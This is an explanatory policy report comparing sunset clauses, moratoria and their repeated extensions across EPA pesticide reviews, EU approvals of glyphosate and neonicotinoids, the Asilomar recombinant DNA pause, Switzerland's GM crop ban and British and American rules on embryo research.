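The EPA missed the 1 October 2026 deadline for completing its pesticide reviews. On 22 September, it still described its review of the weedkiller glyphosate as ongoing, and a month earlier it had asked for comments on a list of studies for a forthcoming health assessment. The agency had issued an interim decision on glyphosate in 2020 but withdrew it in 2022, after the Ninth Circuit rejected its reasoning on cancer. An earlier EPA schedule, *Upcoming Registration Review Actions*, had already put decisions on several other pesticides in fiscal 2027, which began on the day of the deadline. The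 EPA did finish some easier reviews in time. *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (Aidala, 2026) describes a 28 September decision on a chemical that keeps mung bean sprouts from growing long roots, for which the agency found no risks.

Funding explains part of the backlog. Company fees provide only about a third of the pesticide program's funding, according to EPA's *FY25 PRIA Annual Report* (2026), and the agency cannot charge them if its annual appropriation falls below $166 million. An open letter from 30 campaign groups, the Center for Biological Diversity's *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204's 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026), reports that the pesticide office had about 900 staff in 2005 and now has 520.

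Congress may postpone the deadline again. In April the House voted 280 to 142 to remove the most controversial pesticide provisions from its farm bill (farmdoc daily, 2026), but it kept an extension of the review deadline to 2031. Fox (2026), writing for the campaign group Friends of the Earth in *Despite Key Victories, Farm Bill Deal Perpetuates a Broken Food System*, says the compromise text that House and Senate negotiators released on 6 December also includes the extension. Congress had until 11 December to pass that text as part of a year-end funding package, according to *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026).

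The open letter predicts that the industry will ask for another five years in every farm bill. It accepts that most reviews need more time, but says Congress should require at least 100 completed reviews a year, starting with pesticides that other countries have banned. Under its proposal, the deadline would revert to 2026 if the EPA fell behind. The earlier deadline would help people sue the agency for unreasonable delay, but it would not take any pesticide off the market.

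Even without an expiry date, more than 15 percent of review cases had led to the cancellation of some or all uses by April 2023. But a slow review can also give the EPA a reason to put off other requests. In 2018 the advocacy group EWG asked the agency to lower the limit for glyphosate residues on oats. EWG's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2026) asks the D.C. Circuit to order a decision, arguing that the agency has wrongly made the request wait for the general review.

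### How EU approvals expire

The EU approves active substances, the ingredients that kill the pest or weed, and each member country then authorizes the products that contain them. Under a 2009 regulation, a first approval lasts up to 10 years and a renewal up to 15. Approvals last no more than 7 years for "candidates for substitution", the most worrying substances that still qualify for approval.

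A company that wants a renewal has to apply about three years before the approval ends and supply an updated set of studies. One or more national authorities draft an assessment, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it, and the Commission proposes a decision. Representatives of the member states then vote. Approving or rejecting the proposal takes a qualified majority, which is at least 55 percent of the countries with at least 65 percent of the population. If neither side reaches that majority, even on appeal, the Commission can decide by itself.

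The EU's approval of chlorpyrifos had an expiry date, so officials could refuse to renew it without proving that the pesticide damaged DNA. In August 2019 EFSA announced that it could not set a safe level of exposure, because nobody had ruled out damage to DNA and there was evidence of harm to children's developing brains. The Commission refused renewal in January 2020, and the approval ended on the last day of that month, about six months after EFSA's finding. Unresolved doubt was enough to refuse renewal, whereas similar doubt had kept chlorpyrifos on the market in the United States.

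Even so, the approval had originally been due to end in 2016. The Commission had extended it three times while the review was unfinished.

### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, received its first EU-wide approval in July 2002. The Commission has changed the expiry date six times since then.

| Approval due to end | Commission's decision | New end date |
|---|---|---|
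| June 2012 | Extension | December 2015 |
| December 2015 | Extension | June 2016 |
| June 2016 | Extension | December 2017 |
| December 2017 | Five-year renewal | December 2022 |
| December 2022 | Extension | December 2023 |
| December 2023 | Ten-year renewal | December 2033 |

The four extensions added six and a half years without a completed reassessment. In March 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies relied on partly different studies, and the WHO agency gave more weight to tests of commercial mixtures, which contain other chemicals. The EU's chemicals agency sided with EFSA in 2017. That finding mattered because EU law bars approval of known or presumed human carcinogens, with narrow exceptions.

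In 2016 the Commission proposed renewing glyphosate's approval for 15 years but could not get a qualified majority. More than a million people signed a petition for a ban. In November 2017 the member states accepted a five-year renewal, after Germany unexpectedly voted in favor. Because the approval was due to expire, its supporters had to bargain over the length of the renewal.

EFSA completed its next assessment of glyphosate in July 2023. It identified no "critical areas of concern" but listed gaps in the data, including on effects on aquatic plants. Member states voted twice that autumn, without a qualified majority for or against renewal. In November the Commission itself renewed the approval for ten years and banned the use of glyphosate to dry out crops before harvest.

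When governments deadlocked over glyphosate, the decision passed to the Commission, which renewed the approval, even though a law under which approvals end without action should favor opponents in a deadlock. Those who agree with EFSA will see no harm in the renewal, and the evidence that glyphosate poses a cancer risk to consumers is weak. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen with a substance that EFSA considered dangerous.

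### Neonicotinoids

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that companies often apply to seeds, so that the growing plant takes them up and poisons insects that feed on it. The chemicals also reach the plant's pollen and nectar. In January 2013 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) found high risks to bees from three neonicotinoids: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam.

The approvals still had years to run, but the Commission can reopen one at any time if new evidence suggests that a substance no longer meets the standard. In April 2013, 15 member states voted for restrictions and eight voted against, which fell short of a qualified majority. The Commission imposed the restrictions anyway, and from December farmers could not use the three insecticides on most crops that attract bees. In February 2018 EFSA confirmed that most remaining outdoor uses also posed a risk. This time a qualified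 majority supported further restrictions, and from that December the EU allowed the three insecticides only in permanent greenhouses.

Each restriction took effect within a year of EFSA's finding. In 2021 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected Bayer's final appeal against the 2013 restrictions and accepted that the Commission could act while the science was uncertain. The three approvals also had expiry dates. The manufacturers dropped their applications for renewal, and the last approval expired in December 2020 without another vote. In the United States, the EPA opened its review of imidacloprid in 2008, and in April 2026 the campaign groups were still asking it to finish its neonicotinoid reviews first.

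National governments could still get around the restrictions, because EU law lets a country authorize an unapproved product for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means." Several governments used this power year after year, mainly to protect sugar beet from aphids that spread disease. Although France's beet harvest fell by more than a quarter in 2020, and EFSA concluded in 2021 that the 17 exemptions it examined were justified, renewing exemptions every year made them more like permits than emergency measures.

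In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case from Belgium, that a country may not use an emergency exemption to allow treated seeds that the EU has expressly prohibited. France dropped its plan for another exemption within days. The ruling still allows exemptions for substances whose approval has merely expired, so an express ban now restricts national governments more than a lapsed approval does.

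### How routine extensions weaken an expiry date

The 2009 regulation requires the Commission to extend an approval if the review is late "for reasons beyond the control of the applicant." This protects a company from having its product taken off the market because a national authority was short of staff. But delays became so common that the Commission regularly extended long lists of approvals in a single regulation.

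Suppose authorities have approved 450 substances for ten years each, so 45 approvals come up for renewal every year. If the authorities can complete only 30 reviews a year, the backlog grows by 15 a year. After ten years, 150 substances, a third of the total, are on the market only because their approvals were extended.

Automatic extensions also give companies a reason to finish safety studies late. Suppose a pesticide earns 50 million euros a year, and there is a 0.3 probability that an unfinished study will show it to be unsafe. If the approval runs until the review ends, finishing the study a year late gives the company an extra year of sales if the result is bad, worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 million euros on average. If the approval expires on schedule, the same delay loses the company a year of sales if the result is good, which costs it 0.7 × 50 = 35 million euros on average and gives it a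 strong reason to finish quickly.

In February 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, sided with environmental groups that had challenged extensions of the approvals for the fungicides boscalid and dimoxystrobin and for glyphosate. Boscalid's approval had been due to end in July 2018, but the Commission had extended it repeatedly. The court held that extensions are meant to be temporary and exceptional, so the Commission may not grant them automatically. It must check in each case whether the applicant contributed to the delay in the renewal review, for instance by submitting incomplete data. If so, the Commission may not grant the extension.

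This restores the incentive in the example, as long as the Commission looks closely at who caused the delay. It doesn't address the shortage of reviewers, and authorities that can no longer extend approvals freely may rush their reviews, as the FDA may have done before its drug deadlines.

### The proposal for unlimited approvals

Ten months later, in its food safety package of 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed to end the problem by removing the expiry dates from approvals of most active substances. Candidates for substitution and some other substances of concern would still need periodic renewal. The Commission would select other substances for reassessment when new evidence justified it, and would keep its power to reopen any approval.

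The Commission argues that full reviews of substances with no sign of new risks take up experts whom EFSA and national authorities need elsewhere. In the example above, regulators could use the 30 reviews a year for the substances with the most worrying new evidence, or for new biological products that might replace older chemicals. Pesticide makers and many farmers also want more certainty about which products will be allowed. The neonicotinoid restrictions support the Commission's case, because it imposed them in 2013 and 2018 without waiting for approvals to expire.

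Environmental and health groups reply that regular reviews are how authorities find new risks. A company that needs a renewal has to search the recent literature and pay for missing studies. If its approval is unlimited, it has little reason to look for evidence of harm, and independent scientists or regulators have to find enough evidence to start a review. The groups' best example is chlorpyrifos, whose approval the EU ended when the company needed a renewal and could not resolve the doubts about its safety. They also warn that glyphosate could be among the substances whose approvals no longer expire.

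The American record supports the critics. The EPA can also reopen a registration at any time, and it must by law review each one every 15 years, yet it missed the deadline in 2022 and again in 2026. The Commission would rely on a similar power, with no fixed review date for most substances. A compromise would keep the expiry dates but allow a much shorter review when a search of new studies finds nothing of concern. This would save much of the work but still require the company to show that its product remains safe.

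The proposal has to go through the ordinary legislative procedure. At the average pace for laws agreed at first reading, it would pass in about May 2027.

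## Moratoria on genetic engineering

Switzerland's parliament has kept a ban on growing genetically modified (GM) crops in force by extending it, just as the European Commission has kept pesticides on sale by extending approvals that were due to expire. Swiss voters adopted the ban in 2005 as a five-year moratorium, and after five extensions it now runs until the end of 2030. By contrast, a voluntary pause that molecular biologists began in 1974 lasted about seven months. The EU halted new GM approvals for more than five years, although no law required it to.

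### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist warned him of the danger, and he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading. The committee also called for a conference early the next year, which would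 provide an occasion to end the pause.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence proposed by the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Donald Fredrickson reports in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that only four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had helped launch the pause and now wanted to end it without such categorical restrictions.

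The scientists had agreed on ways to contain the experiments without having shown that they were safe. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk with matching precautions. Researchers at the lowest level were to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while those at the highest were to work behind air locks and shower on leaving. Riskier experiments also required weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments stayed off limits, including the cloning of toxin genes. The precautions were to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more.

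### How NIH relaxed the rules

The day after the conference, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They were not law, but NIH was the main funder of the research (National Library of Medicine, *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*) and could enforce them through its grants. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines, and most companies followed them voluntarily. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982) lists the main revisions.

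| Date | What NIH changed |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lowered containment for most experiments, exempted the least risky and added a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and let many researchers notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more host cells and cut notification again |
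| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simplified the rules and required prior approval for fewer experiments |

The 1981 exemption came seven years after the pause began and covered most of the field, since about 80 percent of studies used K-12. That year, two scientists proposed making the NIH guidelines voluntary, but in 1982 the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In 2018 NIH proposed removing the committee's role from the guidelines.

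The most important evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. Further meetings covered viruses and plant diseases. NIH also paid for experiments to test the risk. In the best known, researchers fed or injected mice with *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus, and the first results, in 1979, showed no infections. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. A clean record is weak evidence against very rare disasters, but together with the direct tests it made a strong case for relaxing the rules on K-12.

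NIH took 18 months to act on the Falmouth findings. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they clearly needed revision within six months of their release. He had not included a procedure for changing them, so opponents could attack how NIH went about each revision, and the agency held two hearings and prepared an environmental impact statement before it finished. Once the 1978 version supplied a procedure, NIH made changes about every three months.

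The delay in revision rises to almost four years if counted from Asilomar, where two British bacteriologists presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass its genes to other gut bacteria. Few of the molecular biologists there had experience with epidemics, and Fredrickson later regretted that the drafters had not consulted more experts on infection.

The restrictions could have lasted much longer. In 1977 members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA, including proposals for licensing and for a total moratorium, but none reached the floor of either chamber. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, every relaxation in the table would have required another act.

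One American legislature, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did impose a moratorium. In 1976 it called for a six-month halt to the more hazardous experiments at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board to report before it made a decision. The members were residents with no knowledge of the subject, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

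### Switzerland's five-year ban

On 27 November 2005, 55.7 percent of Swiss voters and a majority in every canton approved a constitutional moratorium on GM farming. Until November 2010, nobody could grow GM crops commercially or use GM animals to produce food. Researchers could still gather evidence during the ban. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, it does not cover field trials or the sale of GM food and animal feed.

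The government soon launched a national research program, NFP 59, with a budget of 12 million francs and about 30 projects. The program was due to finish in 2012, after the moratorium expired. The government therefore asked for three more years so that researchers could finish "without political pressure", as the Swiss Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* puts it. Parliament agreed to this first extension, which was clearly linked to evidence that was not yet available.

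In August 2012 the program reported that it had found no harm to health or the environment from the genetic modification of crops. It concluded that GM and conventional crops could grow in the same country if farmers followed rules to keep them apart, but that the GM crops then available would bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit.

That December, parliament extended the ban to the end of 2017. The government wanted a further extension, to 2021. According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, it planned to use that time to protect GM-free production, preserve consumers' choice and decide how to define regions for GM crops. In 2016 the government proposed grouping GM crops in designated areas. Parliament rejected this coexistence plan but extended the ban to 2021.

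The main dispute over the next extension, to 2025, was about gene editing, which alters a plant's DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. The lower house rejected exemptions for it and voted 144 to 27 for the extension, according to AgroPages' *National Council must report on coexistence and liability*. The ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* reports that both chambers then told the government to propose, by mid-2024, a way of approving new breeding methods according to risk.

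The government missed that deadline. In 2024 an upper-house committee backed another extension, partly because it feared a "legal vacuum" if the ban expired, according to AgroPages. GM crops would still have needed a federal license, but Switzerland had no detailed rules for growing them beside other crops. The committee wanted two more years, while the government wanted five. Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* reports that the lower house approved five by 153 votes to 42, and Swissinfo reports that nobody in the upper house voted against. As with the Patriot Act renewals, unfinished legislation made a simple extension the easiest choice.

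### Values and markets

Supporters of the Swiss ban have reasons besides safety. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* quotes the Swiss Alliance GM-free, a campaign group, which said in 2021 that the extension would strengthen "sustainable Swiss quality agriculture" and secure consumers' freedom of choice. Swiss farmers have high costs and can't easily compete on price, so a GM-free reputation may be worth more to them than a slightly cheaper GM crop, even if studies show that the crop is safe to eat.

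Keeping crops apart also takes more land per hectare of crop when fields are small. Suppose a GM crop needs a buffer strip 50 meters wide on every side. A square field of one hectare, 100 meters on a side, then needs three hectares of buffer. A square field of 25 hectares needs 11 hectares, or less than half a hectare for each hectare of crop. In a country of small farms, much of the buffer would fall on a neighbor's land.

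In a survey, 79 percent of respondents supported extending the ban. The survey came from a platform funded by Syngenta and Bayer, which sell GM seeds, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated support for the ban.

These are legitimate reasons for a democracy to restrict a crop, but they support a lasting farm policy and give no basis for choosing 2017, 2021 or 2030 as an end date. If parliament had defended the ban on those grounds as a permanent law, opponents could have argued about the costs to farmers and breeders. Instead, parliament postponed that debate each time it extended the ban.

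### Why the American pause ended first

The biologists who controlled the 1974 pause also wanted to run the experiments, so every month of waiting gave them a reason to agree on safeguards. Yi (2025) finds that the early experiments at Stanford had aroused excitement as well as fear. In Switzerland, parliament controlled the ban and lost almost nothing by renewing it. Conventional farmers kept a selling point, while the ban hurt plant scientists and breeders whose crops might have become useful later.

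Letting the people with the most to gain control a moratorium is risky. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, told the Asilomar conference that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely by themselves, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The feared hazards never appeared, so the episode is poor evidence of how the biologists would have behaved if early results had been alarming.

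Research continued in both countries, although the American pause delayed some experiments that could have measured the risk. Swiss trials were legal but expensive. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated in 2011 that for every euro spent on research in trials of GM wheat, another 78 cents went on security, after activists had damaged the plants. The Swiss parliament extended the ban four times after the program reported, so a lack of evidence does not explain those extensions.

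The bigger difference was in the conditions for ending each moratorium. Berg's committee had said that adequate containment would be enough to end the pause, so the scientists at Asilomar could end it while the hazards were still uncertain. The Swiss moratorium had an end date but no test for deciding what should happen then. NFP 59's findings could inform parliament but had no legal effect, like the Shafer commission's findings on cannabis.

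### The EU halt that no law imposed

EU law required companies to get approval before selling a GM product. After October 1998 the approvals stopped. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing GM products. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission had the power to break such a deadlock but stopped pushing applications forward. The halt in approvals turned the permit requirement into a moratorium without any change to the law.

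The EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products was never written into law, so opponents had no legal text to repeal. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003, and the EU replied that no moratorium existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that one had operated from June 1999 until at least August 2003 and had caused "undue delay", in breach of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. It also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. The EU had defended the delays by citing scientific uncertainty and its unfinished legislation. The panel answered that a government facing uncertainty can refuse an application or attach conditions, but must decide within a reasonable time. It did not rule on whether GM products were safe.

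The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweet corn after governments again failed to agree. The labeling and tracing rules, which the five governments had set as their condition for ending the halt, had begun to apply in April. The trade complaint probably added pressure, but the timing suggests that meeting this condition mattered more than the ruling, which came two years later.

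Growing GM crops remained contentious, and since 2015 EU countries have been able to ban the cultivation of an approved crop for reasons such as land use or farm policy. More than half have done so. Governments can therefore legally rely on the kind of argument that supporters of the Swiss moratorium make, without having to present it as a dispute about safety.

### New rules for gene-edited plants

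In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants fell under the law on genetically modified (GM) organisms. The Commission proposed separate rules for them in July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted the new rules almost three years later, on 17 June 2026, and they entered into force on 16 July, according to the European Commission. The GM rules will still cover these plants until the new rules apply on 17 July 2028, by which time companies will have waited ten years since the court's ruling.

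The new law divides the plants into two categories, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Once authorities verify this, they will treat the plant like a conventional one. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and still need a risk assessment and authorization. Food Safety Magazine reports that individual countries may ban their cultivation.

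At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1, however small the genetic change. The law also creates no new route to market for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

A coalition of 30 farm and food organizations welcomed the vote, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". For category 1 plants, the law replaces case-by-case authorization with a check of the kind of change the breeder made, so regulators will no longer assess each plant's risks before it goes on sale.

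Switzerland now has to decide whether to follow the EU. The government had planned to send parliament a special law on new breeding methods in early 2026, according to Swissinfo. Opponents of looser rules had launched a popular initiative in September 2024 to keep genetic engineering under strict control, according to AgroPages. Bruno Studer, a professor at ETH Zurich, warns in the university's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that a separate Swiss path would add red tape and make it harder to exchange plant material with the EU. Farmers in neighboring EU countries will be able to grow category 1 crops from July 2028, but unless parliament creates an exception, the moratorium will keep Swiss farmers from growing them until at least the end of 2030.

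## Embryo research under bans, permits and yearly budget riders

Every few years, the Swiss parliament decides whether to extend its moratorium on GM crops or let it end. Britain's law on human embryos divides decisions among three authorities. Parliament forbids some acts outright, ministers can allow new areas of research or treatment if Parliament approves, and a regulator decides on individual projects. Ministers and the regulator have loosened the rules several times since 1990, but the ban on keeping an embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days has not changed. In the United States, Congress restricts embryo research mainly through conditions in spending laws. These conditions expire every year, but Congress has renewed them for decades.

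### Three layers in one act

After the first birth from in vitro fertilization (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended licensed research on embryos up to 14 days old. At about that age an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks where the head-to-tail axis will form. Until then the embryo can split into twins, and it has no nervous system.

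Parliament adopted this plan in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. Nobody may create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a license from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). No license can authorize certain acts, such as putting a human embryo in an animal or keeping one after the primitive streak appears. The streak is legally presumed to have appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in storage, so inspectors can check compliance from dates alone. Anyone who breaks these absolute bans can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

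Within those limits, the HFEA considers each project separately. In September 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to edit genes in donated embryos to find out which genes early development depends on. The HFEA had approved the work by February 2016, on condition that her team kept no embryo past 14 days and put none in a woman.

The HFEA can license research only for purposes listed in the law. In 1990, these mainly concerned infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. Ministers can add purposes by regulation, but the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve the draft first. An EU delegated act, by contrast, takes effect if nobody objects. Members of Parliament can't amend draft regulations, so opponents can't use them to attach other demands.

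Ministers can also use regulations to forbid more uses of embryos, but they have no power to relax the 14-day limit. Parliament can tighten the law quickly. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the act did not cover cloned embryos, because its definition of an embryo referred to fertilization. By 4 December Parliament had passed a new act that made it a crime to place such an embryo in a woman. Since a 2008 amendment, the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* has let ministers close this kind of gap themselves by widening the definition of "embryo" as science develops.

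### Stem cells and mitochondrial donation

In November 1998 American researchers reported that they had grown stem cells from human embryos. These cells can turn into any tissue, and doctors hoped to use them against illnesses such as Parkinson's disease, but the 1990 list of research purposes did not cover such illnesses. In August 2000 an expert group led by the British government's chief medical officer recommended a longer list. On 19 December the Commons approved regulations to extend the list by 366 votes to 174. On 22 January 2001 the Lords voted 212 to 92 against waiting for a committee inquiry, then approved them. The regulations took effect on 31 January, according to DRZE's *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001*.

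The longer list in *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* covered research to increase knowledge about embryo development or serious disease, or to apply that knowledge in treatments. The change came just over two years after the discovery and less than six months after the expert report. Much of the evidence was about what stem cells might do one day. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, says the early promises of cures now seem exaggerated.

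The 2008 amendments banned the use of genetically altered eggs and embryos in treatment, but let ministers make an exception for serious mitochondrial disease. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause fatal disease. The exception could permit mitochondrial donation, in which doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA out of an egg or embryo with faulty mitochondria and into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy ones.

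Ministers did not use this power for more than six years. The HFEA asked a panel of scientists to review the evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel found nothing to suggest that the methods were unsafe, but it wanted further experiments. On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. Three weeks later the Lords rejected a call for delay by 280 to 48 and approved the regulations too. The HFEA waited for a fourth review before it began accepting applications from clinics in December 2016. It also decides on each patient separately.

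In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that seven women had given birth to eight healthy babies after the treatment. Faulty mitochondrial DNA was undetectable in some of the babies and made up at most 16 percent of the total in others, well below the level that usually causes disease. The children are too few and too young to show rare or late effects. If problems appear, the HFEA can refuse the next patient without a vote in Parliament.

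### The 14-day limit

For about 25 years the 14-day limit had little practical effect, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for that long. In May 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for 12 to 13 days, and they stopped because of the limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports embryo research, says the limit also discourages researchers from projects that would end before day 14 but come close to it.

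The case for a change looked weak at first. Jonathan Montgomery had chaired the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body. After a workshop on the question, he wrote that Parliament was unlikely to act without "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*.

The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* record a "clear majority" for changing the law and agreement on 28 days as the new limit. Many miscarriages happen between days 14 and 28, and congenital conditions begin to develop then. After day 28, researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and terminations instead. Each project would have to justify the shortest period it needed, so not every project would get the full 28 days.

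On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended a limit of 30 days. The two extra days would give researchers more scope to study the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. If the tube fails to close properly, the baby has spina bifida or a similar condition. As in the HFEA's plan, each project would have its own time limit, which the regulator would enforce as a license condition.

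Neither body can change the limit. In a Lords debate in June, a minister said there was no time in the current session to reform the act, according to Hansard (2026). Baroness Deech, a former head of the HFEA, suggested letting ministers extend the limit by regulation.

Her suggestion would need an act, and MPs tend to use new bills on embryos to raise other issues, such as abortion. The 1990 Act also lowered the usual time limit for abortion from 28 weeks to 24. Its only major revision took from 2004 to November 2008, according to the Department of Health. During that revision, MPs rejected several proposals to lower the abortion limit again, the closest by 304 votes to 233. Warnock, who opposed extending the 14-day limit, warned that whenever Parliament changed the law on embryo research "the opposition has rallied its forces", as quoted in BioNews' *Proposal to extend 14 day limit on human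 embryo research*. BBC Science Focus reports that some scientists share this worry and would rather keep the 14-day limit than risk tighter rules.

| Who can loosen the rule | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| HFEA | Gene editing in research embryos, 2016 | Under 5 months from the application |
| Ministers, with both Houses | Stem cell research, 2001 | Under 6 months from the expert report |
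| Ministers, with both Houses | Mitochondrial donation, 2015 | Almost 4 years from the first scientific review |
| Parliament, by a new act | 14-day limit | No change more than 10 years after the limit began to matter |

### The American riders

The United States has no national law like the 1990 Act. In 1979 a federal ethics board found research on embryos up to 14 days old acceptable in principle. Federal rules required such a board to review any IVF research before the government could fund it, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. The requirement therefore worked as a funding ban until Congress removed it in 1993. The following year a panel advising NIH recommended federal funding for some embryo research, again with a limit of about 14 days.

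Congress responded with the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a rider (a condition attached to a spending bill) that became law in January 1996. It bars the health department, which includes NIH, from funding research that destroys embryos or the creation of embryos for research. It doesn't apply to private money. In many states a privately funded laboratory can therefore study embryos without anything like an HFEA license, and no federal law requires it to stop at 14 days.

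The rider is a sunset clause with a very short term, because it expires with the spending law that contains it, usually after a year. Congress has nevertheless renewed it for three decades with little debate. It is part of a bill that Congress must pass to keep agencies open, and the drafters usually start from the previous year's text. Anyone who tries to remove it risks delaying the whole budget. Letting the spending law expire doesn't help, because the money for research expires too. When the assault weapons ban lapsed in 2004, by contrast, companies could immediately resume making the guns.

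The wording of the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has hardly changed, but what officials allow under it has. In 1999 the health department's lawyers concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so NIH could fund research on cells that others had extracted with private money. In 2001 President Bush limited the funding to existing cell lines, and in 2009 President Obama lifted that restriction. Two scientists sued, and in 2011 a federal appeals court accepted NIH's reading as a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The judges noted that Congress had kept renewing the same words knowing about the funding, so routine renewal helped the side that wanted looser rules.

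Congress added a second rider in December 2015 to stop trials that would start pregnancies with edited embryos. A trial can start if the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving the application, so only forbidding the agency to spend money on reviews might have let these trials go ahead. The rider instead treats any application involving a heritable change to an embryo as never received, so the 30 days never begin and the FDA can no longer choose to allow the trial.

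The ban also covers mitochondrial donation, because daughters would pass the donor's mitochondria on to their own children. In February 2016, less than two months after the rider became law, a National Academies panel commissioned by the FDA concluded that trials could be ethical if they began with male embryos, since males would not pass the mitochondria on. The rider still prevents the FDA from considering an application. It has faced one serious challenge, in May 2019, when a House subcommittee left it out of a spending bill, but the full committee restored it within two weeks.

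Britain legalized mitochondrial donation in the same year that Congress blocked it. Treatment under the British permits is producing evidence on how the children fare. The American rider expires every year, but it prevents American trials that could inform the decision to renew it.

### Did the limit make the permits possible?

Supporters of the British system often argue that MPs accepted licensed research because the law set limits on it. An American bill on superintelligence also pairs a ban with permits, so it matters whether this argument is right.

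The votes only partly support it. In February 1985, seven months after Warnock's committee proposed the 14-day limit, the Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, but the bill later ran out of time. In April 1990 MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The proposed limit was the same in both years, so it can't explain the reversal by itself. Turnout may explain some of the change, since it rose from 304 MPs to 557. Between the votes, two medical bodies had set up a voluntary licensing system, which showed how permits would work, and scientists had campaigned hard. Days before the 1990 vote, a London team reported the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested to avoid inherited disease.

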